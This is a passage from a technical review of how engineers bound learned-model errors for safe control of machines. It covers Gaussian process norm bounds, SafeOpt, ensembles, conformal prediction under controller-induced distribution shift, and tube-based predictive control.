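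The grid exists only in the proof, so it can be extremely fine. For states between −1 and 1 and δ = 0.01, a grid spacing of 0.01 gives a multiplier of about 4.5, and a spacing a million times finer raises it only to 6.9. The finer grid makes the extra term almost vanish, so even a poor estimate of L has little effect on the error bound. Lederer and colleagues show how to compute an estimate of L from the prior. In their simulation, this estimate was 10 to 100 times too large, which made little difference. The safety bound for the simulated system was still rather conservative.

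However, the probability in this guarantee again includes the random draw of f. A 99% guarantee can therefore fail for nearly every recording from one particular machine, if that machine's f belongs to a set of functions with only 1% prior probability. The prior covers a much wider range of functions. With the squared exponential kernel, it gives some probability to functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function, including the straight line that has no finite norm, but that probability may be tiny. Fiedler and colleagues consider the approach unsuitable where safety has to hold for one fixed, unknown function.

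### Nobody knows how to choose B

In 2019 Lederer and colleagues complained that the constants in the norm-based bounds had kept engineers from applying them rigorously. Fiedler and colleagues concluded that, at present, an engineer can't obtain B from knowledge of a machine except in trivial cases. The many existing formulas for the norm don't help. Some build it up from the function's exact values at finitely many points, but these give only lower limits, as with the swing from 1 to −1, because there may always be a sharper wiggle between the points. Others express the norm as a kind of energy in which high frequencies count for more. This helps intuition, but an engineer can't calculate that energy for an unknown function.

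Choosing a very large B as a precaution does not solve the problem, because the error bound becomes so wide that the controller can't do anything. Without a sense of the norm's size, nobody can tell whether a given B is very large, either. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that algorithms of this type cannot ensure safety in practice as long as it depends on B.

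Fiedler and colleagues examine SafeOpt, a family of algorithms that tune a controller on the running machine and test only settings that the error bound shows to be safe. Here x is a controller setting and f(x) is the resulting performance, which must stay above a threshold, but the regression and the bound are the same as for dynamics. Every implementation they knew of had replaced β with a fixed number, usually 2, 3 or 4. The older formulas gave values so large that the algorithm often could not explore. A fixed number lets it explore, but the proof of safety no longer applies.

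Fiedler and colleagues tested how much this matters. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 on the interval from −2 to 2. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set. With β = 2, the true function left the band somewhere in 27% of the data sets on average. This share varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. The test was hard because all the measurements came from between 0 and 1, which left three quarters of the interval without data, but the bound is supposed to hold over the whole interval.

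They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with a norm of 10, and counted the runs in which it tested an unsafe setting. In the table, 0% performance is the safety threshold and 100% is the function's maximum.

| Version | Never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
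| B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| B = 20 (too large) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| Lipschitz-only version | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

The theorem's limit of 1% applies to each function separately. With B = 2.5, the figure for the worst function was 13.4%, but the average was only 0.86%, so a designer who tested the algorithm on many functions and looked at the average might think that the bound was working. An engineer has only one machine and does not know whether it is an average case or the worst one.

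With the correct B, there were no violations in a million runs, so the theorem is conservative. But almost a third of the runs never got beyond their starting point, and with B set to twice the correct value, more than two thirds never did. In this test, an engineer who guessed B too low by a factor of four would have a dangerous algorithm.

Knowing B does not guarantee safety if the kernel is wrong. SafeOpt again broke the safety limit when the assumed length scale was four times too long, even with the true norm of the function. The paper gives a violation rate of 12.57% over all runs but only 9.43% for the worst function. These can't both be right, so the exact size of the effect is unclear.

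### Relying on a Lipschitz constant alone

The last row of the table is Fiedler and colleagues' own proposal, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation. It still uses a Gaussian process to decide which setting is worth testing, but not to decide which settings are safe. For that it needs only a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the noise. If a test at x₁ gave the result y, the true performance there is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L times the distance. So a new setting x is safe if

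y − E − L·|x − x₁| ≥ h,

where h is the safety threshold. If L and E are correct, this is a worst-case guarantee. The factor β now affects only how well the algorithm explores, and engineers can tune it freely.

The same reasoning works for dynamics. In the running example, suppose the designer knows only that the slope of f never exceeds 1.5 in size and the noise never exceeds 0.1. The trial that started at 0.5 ended at 0.66, so f(0.5) is between 0.56 and 0.76, and f(1) must be between −0.19 and 1.51. This is the set-membership approach with a limit on the slope in place of a formula for the model. If the designer also knew that f is a straight line through zero, the range for f(1) would narrow to 1.12 to 1.5.

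Engineers can at least discuss a Lipschitz constant, since it limits how sensitive one quantity is to another. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving it from physics or detailed simulations. If failure is unacceptable, engineers can't estimate it from tests on the machine, because those tests would already have to be safe. In their experiments, Fiedler and colleagues computed the constant from the true function and added 10%, which nobody can do with a real machine. The zero violations in the table therefore confirm that the method works with a correct constant, but not that an engineer could find one. Fiedler and colleagues also have no proof that the algorithm explores well, although it did in every experiment.

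For controller tuning, a single Lipschitz constant can be useless even if it is correct, because performance changes abruptly where the loop becomes unstable. In the running example with the controller u = −kx, starting at 0.1 without noise, the distance from the target after 100 steps is 0.013 for k = 0.22, 0.72 for k = 0.18 and about 1,400 for k = 0.1. A Lipschitz constant valid for all three must be at least 17,000. If the distance may not exceed 1, each test would then establish safety only for values of k within 0.00006 of the one tested. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the norm, and therefore uses separate norms for small regions around the settings already tested.

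### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and Krishnan's group also tries to estimate B rather than guess it. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions from the kernel's function space that fit the measurements so far to within the noise, computes the norm of each, and sets B near the largest of these norms. With the paper's settings, it can ignore just under 80 of the largest norms and still guarantee, with 99% confidence, that B is large enough with a probability of at least 90%. In a test on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10, B was too small for two.

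The guarantee requires the norm of the true function to be a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the true function is fixed, that nobody can sample from the distribution that produced it, and that their method therefore amounts to choosing a prior. An earlier version of the method, in *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), assumed instead that the average norm of the generated functions is at least as large as the norm of the true one.

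The assumption lies in the range of heights used to generate the random functions. Each function is a sum of about 500 bumps, whose heights are random between −1 and 1 except for the few that make the function fit the data. Such a sum typically has a norm of about 13, whatever the true function is. With heights between −0.1 and 0.1, the norm would be about 1.3. The large typical norm probably helps explain why the method so rarely underestimated norms of up to 10, especially with few measurements. The test functions were also sums of random bumps, so we can learn little from the test about functions of another kind. Even so, an estimate that adapts as data come in seems better than a fixed guess. In one of the paper's examples, where the true norm was 5, SafeOpt tested unsafe settings with B = 1 and failed to find the best setting in time with B = 25, while the new algorithm avoided both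 problems.

### Bounds from sampled functions

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) does not use the norm. The designer specifies a way to generate random functions that agree with the data, and the algorithm draws many of them. At each point, the upper bound is the highest value among the drawn functions and the lower bound is the lowest. The functions need not be smooth and may even jump, which would suit a machine that makes and breaks contact with something.

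In one example on a grid of 1,000 points, the standard theorem required drawing 21,338 functions to guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that the true function stays within the band everywhere with a probability of at least 90%. But only a few of the drawn functions touch the edge of the band anywhere, and the others could be left out without changing it. A refined theorem that uses this fact required only 674 functions, 28 of which touched the edge.

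We can see why so few can suffice by assuming that the true function is one more draw from the same source. Each of the 675 functions is then equally likely to be the true one. The true function leaves the band only if it is one of the few that determine the edge of the band around all 675. If about 28 functions again determine that edge, the chance of this is about 28 in 675, or 4%. The theorem guarantees only that the chance is at most 10%, because the drawn functions may be an unlucky sample.

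The argument fails if the true function does not come from the same source. The designer chooses that source, and even if the original prior was right, the match is a modelling assumption because the algorithm generally fits the functions to the data differently from exact Bayesian updating. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong choice to future work. Their safety theorem also covers each test separately rather than the whole series. If each of 20 tests has a 90% guarantee and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 88%. They had no failures in 20 tests on a real pendulum, which is encouraging but comes from a single series.

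### Tighter kernel bounds

Other researchers still rely on the norm but try to tighten the bound that depends on it. Recent examples are *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (Lahr and colleagues, 2025), which assumes a limit on the total energy of the noise, and work by Prajapat and colleagues (2025) on predicting which states a system can reach. According to Tokmak and colleagues, both are worst-case bounds that still need a tight upper limit on the norm. In the formula for β, a better treatment of the noise can reduce only the second term. B would remain even with perfect sensors, because only an assumption about f can limit how it behaves between the data points.

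## Can neural networks report their own errors?

A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel is only reliable near recorded points, so it needs far more of them when the state has many components. For one variable between −1 and 1, four well-placed points put every state within 0.25 of a recording. The state of a four-legged robot may consist of 45 numbers, and covering each of them as finely would take 4⁴⁵ points, about 10²⁷. A camera image contains far more than 45 numbers. A smooth kernel also represents abrupt changes badly, such as the change in dynamics when a foot touches the ground.

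Engineers often use neural networks for these systems. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable weights, adds constants and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded next states. Schoellig and colleagues explain that networks suit systems the designer knows little about, because they can approximate a very wide range of functions.

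A plain network outputs a predicted next state but no estimate of its error. A network trained only on trials from x = 0.5 computes a prediction for x = 1 in the same way as for x = 0.5. For a straight line, the standard error can be derived from least squares, but a network usually has so many weights that many settings of them fit the recordings equally well and give different predictions elsewhere. Training returns only one of these settings.

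### Deep ensembles

The most common remedy is to train several networks and compare them. A *deep ensemble* works as follows:

1. Train M networks with the same architecture on the same data, each from different random starting weights and with the data in a different random order.
2. For a new state and input, compute each network's prediction f₁, …, f_M.
3. Use their average μ as the prediction.
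4. Use their spread, u = (1/M)·Σ‖fₘ − μ‖², as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

If five networks predict 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 for the same state, their mean is μ = 1.3 and their variance is u = 0.02, which is a standard deviation of about 0.14. The hope is that the networks agree where the data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere. Small ensembles seem to be enough, since *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found no appreciable improvement beyond ten networks.

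The members of an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. Suppose the true rule is again 1.2x + 0.4x³, all the trials start at x = 0.5, and each member is a straight line a·x. Least squares has only one solution here, so every member reaches a ≈ 1.3 whatever its starting weight. The ensemble then has no spread at x = 1, where its error is about 0.3.

A more flexible model has the opposite problem. Each ensemble member now has the correct form, a·x + c·x³, and is trained on the same trials by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a and c in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The trials determine only that 0.5a + 0.125c = 0.65. Many pairs satisfy this equation, and each member ends at the pair closest to its random starting point. If the starting values of a and c have mean zero and standard deviation α, the predictions at x = 1 average 1.53, which is 0.07 below the true value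 of 1.6. The standard deviation of the predictions is 0.73α, so it is 0.73 for α = 1 and 0.007 for α = 0.01, although the data and the error of the average are the same in both cases.

Young proved a general version of this for linear models. In directions that the data don't determine, the ensemble's variance differs from the correct Bayesian value by a factor of (α/τ)², where τ is the standard deviation of the prior on the weights. Practical ensembles lie between the two examples, partly because engineers stop training early and tune α. That may be why they often work, but their spread still isn't an error bound.

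Experiments with real networks also show that ensemble members can agree when they are wrong. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that members of ensembles that process graph data had different weights but computed nearly the same function, and their predictions stayed close on unfamiliar inputs even as their errors grew. *Position* (2025) found that when all members share a systematic bias, an ensemble can understate epistemic uncertainty and overstate aleatoric uncertainty, because it treats the bias as noise.

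### Bayesian approximations and Lipschitz bounds

A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. Computing that distribution exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so engineers approximate it. *Monte Carlo dropout* makes many predictions with a trained network, switching off a random part of it each time, and measures how much the predictions vary. The *Laplace approximation* replaces the true distribution with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. Both need only one trained network, but dropout, like an ensemble, needs several passes for each prediction. *ELLIPSE* (2026) describes the resulting delay as prohibitive for real-time robotics and instead uses *evidential* learning, which trains the network to output a prediction and both kinds of uncertainty in one pass.

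None of these methods consistently performs best in comparisons. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), networks predicted how a car's bumper beam deforms. The bands from Monte Carlo dropout covered the correct result in all five held-out simulations and required only one training run, and the paper questions whether ensembles should be the default. But five simulations are very few. A method that covers a whole simulation only 60% of the time would still cover all five about 8% of the time.

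*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) found that, for a robot policy with 550 million parameters, disagreement within an ensemble of two separately trained networks tracked the robot's success rate much better than a Laplace approximation of the last layer did. The two networks were also faster to train.

Lipschitz bounds don't rely on probability. Schoellig and colleagues describe *spectral normalization*, which rescales each weight matrix during training to limit how much it can amplify its input. If the nonlinear functions between the layers don't amplify differences between their inputs, the product of these limits bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. This product often overestimates the constant. For example, a small network can represent 1.2x exactly as max(0, 1.2x) − max(0, −1.2x), but its two weight matrices can amplify their inputs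 by up to about 1.7 and 1.4, which gives a bound of 2.4 instead of 1.2.

Bounding the model error from a limit on the network's slope also requires a limit on the true system's slope. Suppose both slopes are at most 1.5, the network reproduces a trial from x = 0.5 exactly, and the noise never exceeds 0.1. The error is then at most 0.1 at x = 0.5 and at most 0.1 + (1.5 + 1.5)·0.5 = 1.6 at x = 1. This bound is valid but far too wide for a system whose limit is 1. Slope limits, known as Lipschitz constants, have been more useful for proving that a control loop containing a network is stable.

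### Ensembles in reinforcement learning

In 2018, Chua and colleagues introduced PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which became a standard way to plan with learned dynamics. According to *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026), each member of such an ensemble trains on its own random resample of the data and predicts a normal distribution over the next state. The variance within the members' predictions represents process noise, and the variance between their averages represents epistemic uncertainty. To predict many steps ahead, the planner simulates many trajectories and picks a member at random at every step.

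PETS averages over this uncertainty. Two methods from 2020 penalise it, because they learn only from recorded data and so can't test a doubtful prediction on the machine. MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's uncertainty from the reward that the model predicts:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ·u.

MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, treats a state and input as unknown if the predictions of any two models in its ensemble differ by more than a threshold, and gives the controller a large penalty for going there. The penalty discourages an optimiser from exploiting model error in unfamiliar regions, but only where the models disagree.

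A penalty may only need u to be larger where the error is larger, since the designer can tune λ, but a safety margin needs the actual size of the error. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested both properties on the Robotic World Model, a published model of a four-legged robot by Li, Krause and Hutter, using ten 20-second recordings. A later version of the model uses the disagreement among five ensemble members as a penalty.

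The disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect) at a horizon of 100 steps, or two seconds. But the errors were much larger than the disagreement implied. At 100 steps, only 4.6% of them fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected if errors are normally distributed and the predicted standard deviation is correct.

Part of the reason is that when the published code predicts several steps ahead, it feeds the ensemble's average prediction back into every member after each step, so their differences can't accumulate. In the running example, two members with a = 1.1 and a = 1.3 that start from x = 0.1 without control predict 0.26 and 1.38 after ten steps if each continues from its own predictions. If both start every step from their average, they predict 0.57 and 0.67. Singh let each member of the robot model continue from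 its own predictions, which raised the share from 4.6% to 33%. The members also have most of their layers in common, which limits how much they can disagree.

Each member also outputs a standard deviation σ for the noise, but training drives it towards zero. The code draws a random prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ and penalises its squared distance from the true value y. On average this penalty is (y − μ)² + σ², which is smallest at σ = 0 however noisy the system is.

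Rescaling the disagreement separately for each horizon, using nine recordings and testing on the tenth, corrected the share of errors within one standard deviation. It did not correct the share within two, which matters more for safety because it concerns the larger errors. Singh tested one robot with one gait and did not train a controller, so the effect on control is unknown. The original method was never claimed to give calibrated intervals, but anyone who used its disagreement as a safety margin would have been badly misled.

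### Conformal prediction

Rescaling with held-out data is a good idea, and *conformal prediction* turns it into a method with a proof. It works with any model and doesn't require the errors to follow a particular distribution. Vovk and colleagues developed it in a book of 2005. The common version, *split* conformal prediction, goes like this:

1. Set aside n cases that played no part in training.
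2. Compute the model's error on each and rank the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the k-th smallest as the bound q, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.

The error on a new case is then at most q with probability at least 1−δ. For a probability of 95%, δ is 0.05. With 99 held-out cases, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so q is the 95th smallest error. With 19 cases, k is 19 and q is the largest error. With 18 cases, 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, so k rounds up to 19. There is no 19th error, so a finite bound at this level requires at least 19 cases.

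The proof assumes that the n held-out errors and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability distribution stays the same if we shuffle their order. Independent cases from the same source satisfy this assumption. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1 among all the errors, with ties broken at random. If its rank is at most k, at most k − 1 held-out errors are smaller, so it can't exceed q, the k-th smallest held-out error. The new error is therefore at most q with probability at least k/(n+1), and k was chosen to make k/(n+1) at least 1−δ.

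The bound q is therefore valid for both good and poor models, but it is wider for poor ones. The measured error usually includes process noise, so q covers both model error and noise. A controller that adds a separate margin for noise would count the noise twice.

The 95% is an average over possible sets of held-out cases as well as over new cases. A designer who happens to draw 19 easy cases will keep using a bound that is too small. If the errors vary continuously, about 14% of designers with 19 cases, and about 2.5% of those with 99, will get a bound that covers fewer than 90% of new cases. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule that controls this risk by taking a larger held-out error as the bound. With 200 cases, the ordinary rule for 90% coverage takes the 181st smallest error. The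 stricter rule takes the 196th to give 90% confidence that the coverage is at least 90%.

### Covering a whole trajectory

A bound for one step isn't enough for a controller that has to stay safe for 100 steps. Steps from the same run are also related to each other, so they can't serve as 100 separate cases. The usual solution is to treat each *run* as one case and use its largest error as the score:

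s = max(e₁, e₂, …, e_T),

where e_t is the error at step t. If s is at most q, every error in the run is at most q. Conformal prediction on n recorded runs therefore gives a bound that holds for all T steps at once with probability at least 1−δ.

Bounding the largest error in each run requires far fewer runs than bounding each step separately and adding up the chances of failure. For a bound that holds with 95% probability over 100 steps, the separate approach needs a failure probability of 0.05% at each step, which takes at least 1,999 runs instead of 19. But because the largest error in each run determines the bound, it is the same at every step and may be too wide for most of them.

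Some methods apply the same idea to the controlled system's behavior instead of the model. *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2026) bounds how far the system strays from its planned path, so the bound accounts for how model errors affect the whole control loop.

### When the controller changes the distribution

Exchangeability fails once the designer uses the bound to build a new controller. The held-out runs came from the old controller. The new one visits different states and applies different inputs, so the model's errors come from a different distribution.

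The running example shows how much this can reduce coverage. Suppose the model has â = 1.12, the true value is 1.2, and the noise is spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. Held-out trials from x = 0.5 without input give errors of |0.04 + w|, and with many trials the 95% bound is about 0.13. A new controller with gentler corrections may let the state drift towards x = 1, where the error is |0.08 + w|. This error exceeds 0.13 in a quarter of cases, always in the direction of the limit, so coverage falls from 95% to 75% even though the bound was calculated correctly.

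Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in which the guarantee fails completely. In continuous time, the model is that x changes at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1+x)·u, so the model has the wrong sign for the input's effect. The state x starts between 0 and 1 and is safe while it is at least 0. The old controller always applies u = −0.3, which in reality pushes x upwards, so every recorded run is safe. The conformal bound on the model error over two seconds is about 1.34.

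The new controller treats this bound as a safety margin. According to the model, a positive input moves x away from the unsafe region, so the controller applies a large positive input, which actually drives x towards it. The stronger input also raises the model error above 2.5, nearly twice the bound, from the start, and every run ends up unsafe. The margin caused the failure, because without it the controller would never have applied a positive input and the state would have stayed safe.

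Average coverage can be misleading even when the controller stays the same. If 4% of a car's recorded stops were on wet roads and the bound failed on all of them, it could still cover 96% of stops overall. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that calibration on average does not guarantee calibration in rare situations that are critical for safety. A separate bound for wet roads would fix this, but it needs at least 19 wet stops for 95% coverage, and someone has to know beforehand to treat wet roads as a separate group. For many machines, engineers are least willing to collect data in the most dangerous situations.

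### Repairs and their costs

One repair is to assume a limit on how much the distribution can change and widen the bound to match, as *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) does. For example, if no event can become more than 3 percentage points likelier, a bound that holds with 98% probability on the old data still holds with at least 95% probability on the new data. A 98% bound requires at least 49 held-out cases, compared with 19 for a 95% bound. Meeting that requirement is easier than establishing the 3-point limit, which somebody has to know before running the new controller.

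*Weighted* conformal prediction is more precise. It gives more weight to old cases that are more likely under the new controller. The weights are ratios of probability densities, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) attributes the limited practical use of these methods to the difficulty of computing those ratios, especially in high dimensions. Its solution is to set a limit on the ratio and constrain the new controller to stay within it. If the new controller makes no outcome more than twice as likely as before, a 5% chance of failure can rise to at most 10%. The drawback is that a single update can't move the controller far from the old one, even if a much better controller exists.

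Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose alternating between the two steps. They run the current controller, compute a conformal bound q from its runs, and choose the next margin r so that it also allows for the change of controller:

r = q + κ·|r − r_old|.

Here κ limits how much the largest error in a run can change when the margin changes by one unit. If κ is below 1, the equation has a simple solution. For example, with r_old = 2.75, q = 2.3 and κ = 0.3, the next margin is 2.40. The guarantee then holds for each new controller, with the stated confidence. The proof that the margin settles near a fixed value requires κ to be below 1/3.

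They tested this in simulation on a robot that crosses a maze of 17 round obstacles, with a target of 90% coverage:

| Method | Share of runs within the error bound |
|---|---|
| Calibrate once, before changing the controller | 66.8% |
| Recalibrate after each change, without an allowance | 87.2% |
| Recalibrate with the allowance κ | 99.8% |

None of the three methods led to a collision in the maze, so losing the guarantee did not make the robot unsafe there. In a second test, on a pendulum, calibrating once worked well. The allowance restores the guarantee, but at 99.8% it was considerably more cautious than necessary.

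This repair has other serious drawbacks. Each update in these tests took 200 new runs, and the first controller has no guarantee. To calculate κ, the designer needs Lipschitz constants for the true dynamics, the model and the controller, and the value given by the standard formula grows exponentially with the length of the run. The repair therefore relies on assumptions about the dynamics, which conformal prediction alone does not need.

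People can react to a new controller. If a car starts to drive more assertively, pedestrians may wait longer, so recordings of their earlier behaviour no longer apply. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) recalibrates repeatedly in such settings and looks for a controller whose use causes no further change in people's behaviour. The bound can also be updated while the machine runs, but only if the machine can compare its predictions with the correct values. ELLIPSE, which predicts waypoints for a robot, would need a person to supply the correct waypoints.

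### World models that predict video

The largest learned models of dynamics predict video from a camera image and a sequence of robot commands. They may have billions of parameters, which makes training several for an ensemble impractical. A recent alternative is to train a small extra network, a *probe*, that uses the model's internal activity to estimate where the prediction is wrong.

In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained such a probe to estimate, for each small part of a predicted frame, the probability that its error is below a chosen threshold. One version minimises the *Brier score*, (p̂ − y)², where p̂ is the estimated probability and y is 1 if the error is below the threshold and 0 if not. If the true probability is p, the expected score is p(1−p̂)² + (1−p)p̂², which is smallest at p̂ = p. Training therefore rewards the probe for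 estimating the true probability, at least for data like its training data.

On held-out recordings from a robot arm, the estimated probabilities matched the observed frequencies closely. Confidence tracked error much less closely, with correlations of −0.37 for the version with a fixed threshold and −0.17 for the version that accepts any threshold. Both results are possible because, if 90% of all parts are accurate, a probe that outputs 0.9 everywhere is perfectly calibrated but can't locate errors. Singh's ensemble ranked errors well but misjudged their size. A controller that has to avoid bad predictions needs estimates that are well calibrated and also rank errors well.

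Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 runs on a real robot arm under unfamiliar conditions, such as new lighting, new background objects or a towel attached to the gripper. In the examples they show, the probe marked the parts of the video where the model had invented or distorted objects. They report that the probe's estimates stayed calibrated, but acknowledge that the theoretical guarantee covers only conditions like those in training.

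In *ConfAL-WM*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to a 2.33-billion-parameter model and tested it on simulated two-armed robots. The rank correlation between estimated risk and actual error was 0.54 for small parts of a frame and about 0.6 for whole frames and tasks. The probe was worse at finding the largest errors. The 5% of parts with the highest estimated risk included fewer than a quarter of the 5% with the largest errors, based on an overlap of 0.13 (parts in both groups divided by parts in either).

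Liu and colleagues describe the probe's output as a ranking signal and use it to decide which tasks the model needs more training data for. Among the selection methods they compared, models trained on data chosen this way ranked first on seven of nine quality measures. Choosing training data is a sensible use of the signal, because a missed error makes the model somewhat less accurate but doesn't cause a collision. They tested the probe only on single prediction steps, so its value over long predictions is still unknown.

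Some world models skip the video and predict only a compressed, or *latent*, state. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested whether such models predict the effects of actions. The study applied the same sequence of actions to a simulated running robot and to the model, then compared the actual and predicted changes in the robot's speed five steps later. Three versions of one model represented the current speed fairly well, but their predictions of how actions would change it were worse than predicting no effect. The predicted change in the latent state as a whole pointed in roughly the right direction, so a general measure of prediction error would have looked fine. But the part of that change that determines speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and about twice as large as it should have been.

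Five versions of another model also had errors, but much milder ones. Vakalis found that the usual training measure did not reveal the problem in a third family, which had five sizes of model. The largest model was among the best at predicting rewards, but it was the worst at predicting changes in task quantities such as speed, and it performed very poorly when used for planning.

Ensemble disagreement ranked prediction errors usefully near the training data but less well further away. Vakalis also tested a score that combined disagreement with a measure of how well the training data covered a situation. On new kinds of data, the combined score ranked errors worse than disagreement alone.

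## How does a controller turn an error bound into a safety guarantee?

Once the designer has an error bound, the usual next step is to treat the model error as extra noise, as Dean and colleagues did to prove stability. The true system then equals the learned model plus a disturbance of limited size, and control engineers have long had methods for keeping such systems within their limits. In the one-variable example with the estimate â, this means writing

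x(t+1) = â·x(t) + u(t) + d(t), where d(t) = (a − â)·x(t) + w(t).

This equation is exact because d contains everything the model leaves out. If a is within 0.08 of â, the noise never exceeds 0.1 in size, and the state is within its limit of 1, then d is at most 0.08 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.18 in size. Schoellig and colleagues define the disturbance the same way for linear systems with many states, where it also includes the error in B multiplied by the input.

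The argument works one step at a time. If the state is within its limit now, the disturbance is at most 0.18, and the controller only has to ensure that a disturbance of this size can't push the next state over the limit. The argument is therefore not circular, even though the limit on d relies on |x| ≤ 1, which is what the designer wants to prove.

### Planning with a margin

Suppose the controller plans a path z on the model with planned inputs v, so that z(t+1) = â·z(t) + v(t). The real state will drift away from the plan, so the controller adds feedback to pull it back:

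u(t) = v(t) − (â − 0.5)·(x(t) − z(t)).

Subtracting the plan from the true system gives the deviation e = x − z, which follows

e(t+1) = 0.5·e(t) + d(t).

Each step halves the old deviation and adds at most 0.18. A deviation that starts at zero can therefore never exceed 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.045 + …, which sums to 0.36. If the plan keeps |z| ≤ 0.64, the real state stays within |x| ≤ 1. Engineers call the band around the plan a *tube* and planning with a limit of 0.64 instead of 1 *constraint tightening*.

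The table shows how the planning limit changes with the error bound. The number of trials is calculated by assuming that each trial starts from x = 0.5 and that the error bound is two standard errors. A bound of that size holds for only about 95% of recordings.

| Error bound on a | Trials | Largest disturbance | Margin | Planning limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 25 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.04 | 100 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
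| 0.02 | 400 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 0 (a known exactly) | – | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

More data can reduce the original margin of 0.36 by at most 0.16. The other 0.20 covers the noise, which remains however well the designer knows a. The benefit of extra data also diminishes quickly. The first 75 extra trials reduce the margin by 0.08, and the next 300 reduce it by only 0.04.

In *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result for linear systems with normally distributed noise. Their margin is the sum of a model-error term, which shrinks to zero if the data keep exciting every direction, and a noise term, which does not. The noise term is √(2rn/δ), where n is the number of states, r is a known upper limit on the noise variance and δ is the accepted chance of failure at each step. For one state and a standard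 deviation of 0.1, it is 0.63 for δ = 0.05 and 1.41 for δ = 0.01, which is more than the whole limit in the running example. These values are larger than necessary. For normal noise at δ = 0.05, 0.22 would be enough, even if half of δ is set aside for model error. The paper therefore also estimates the noise covariance from the data, so more data can reduce the noise term too if the designer's initial estimate of the noise level was poor.

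Stronger feedback can also shrink the margin. If it cancelled the whole deviation at every step, the margin would be 0.18 instead of 0.36, but the inputs would react more strongly to sensor errors. Feedback also uses up part of the input range. With â = 1.2, the feedback above may need corrections of up to 0.25, so an actuator limited to 0.5 leaves only about 0.25 for the plan.

The margin of 0.36 is conservative because it assumes the model error is always as large as it is at x = 1. If the plan stays at zero, the state stays close to zero, where an error in the parameter a has less effect, and the deviation can't exceed 0.24. A margin that varies with the state could be smaller near zero, but it takes more computation.

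### Tube-based predictive control

Like DeePC, *tube-based predictive control* applies only the first input of each plan and then plans again. Each plan must satisfy the tightened limits on states and inputs and end in a *terminal set*, an invariant set in which a simple feedback rule can keep the planned state forever. Without a terminal set, a car's plan could satisfy every limit and still end at full speed one metre from a wall.

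The terminal set also ensures that if the controller has a valid plan now, it will have one at the next step, as long as the disturbance stays within its bound. Engineers call this *recursive feasibility*. The controller can construct the new plan by dropping the first input of the current one and adding an input from the terminal rule at the end. The designer therefore only has to check that a valid plan exists at the start.

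For linear systems with linear limits, the designer can compute the tube in advance. At each step, the controller then only has to solve a quadratic program, a kind of convex problem that standard software solves quickly. For nonlinear systems, the problem is generally not convex, and the solver may fail to find a plan even when one exists.

If no plan satisfies all the limits, many controllers let the state exceed a limit by a *slack* amount and add a penalty for the slack to the cost. Schoellig and colleagues explain that, for convex problems, a large enough linear penalty ensures that the controller exceeds a limit only when no plan can satisfy all of them. The machine keeps running, but without a guarantee while the slack is in use. Reinforcement learning often relaxes safety further by limiting only the expected total of violations. A limit of one expected violation per run allows one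 violation in every run, or 100 violations in one run out of 100.

### Barrier functions

A safety filter can work with any controller, including a neural network trained by trial and error, because it only checks the proposed inputs. One common filter uses a *control barrier function*, a function b(x) that is at least zero exactly on the set of states the designer wants to stay in. The filter requires that b not fall too fast, for example that

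b(next state) ≥ 0.5·b(present state).

If b is at least zero now, it then stays at least zero. In the running example, we can take b(x) = 1 − |x|, the distance to the limit, so this distance may shrink by at most half in each step.

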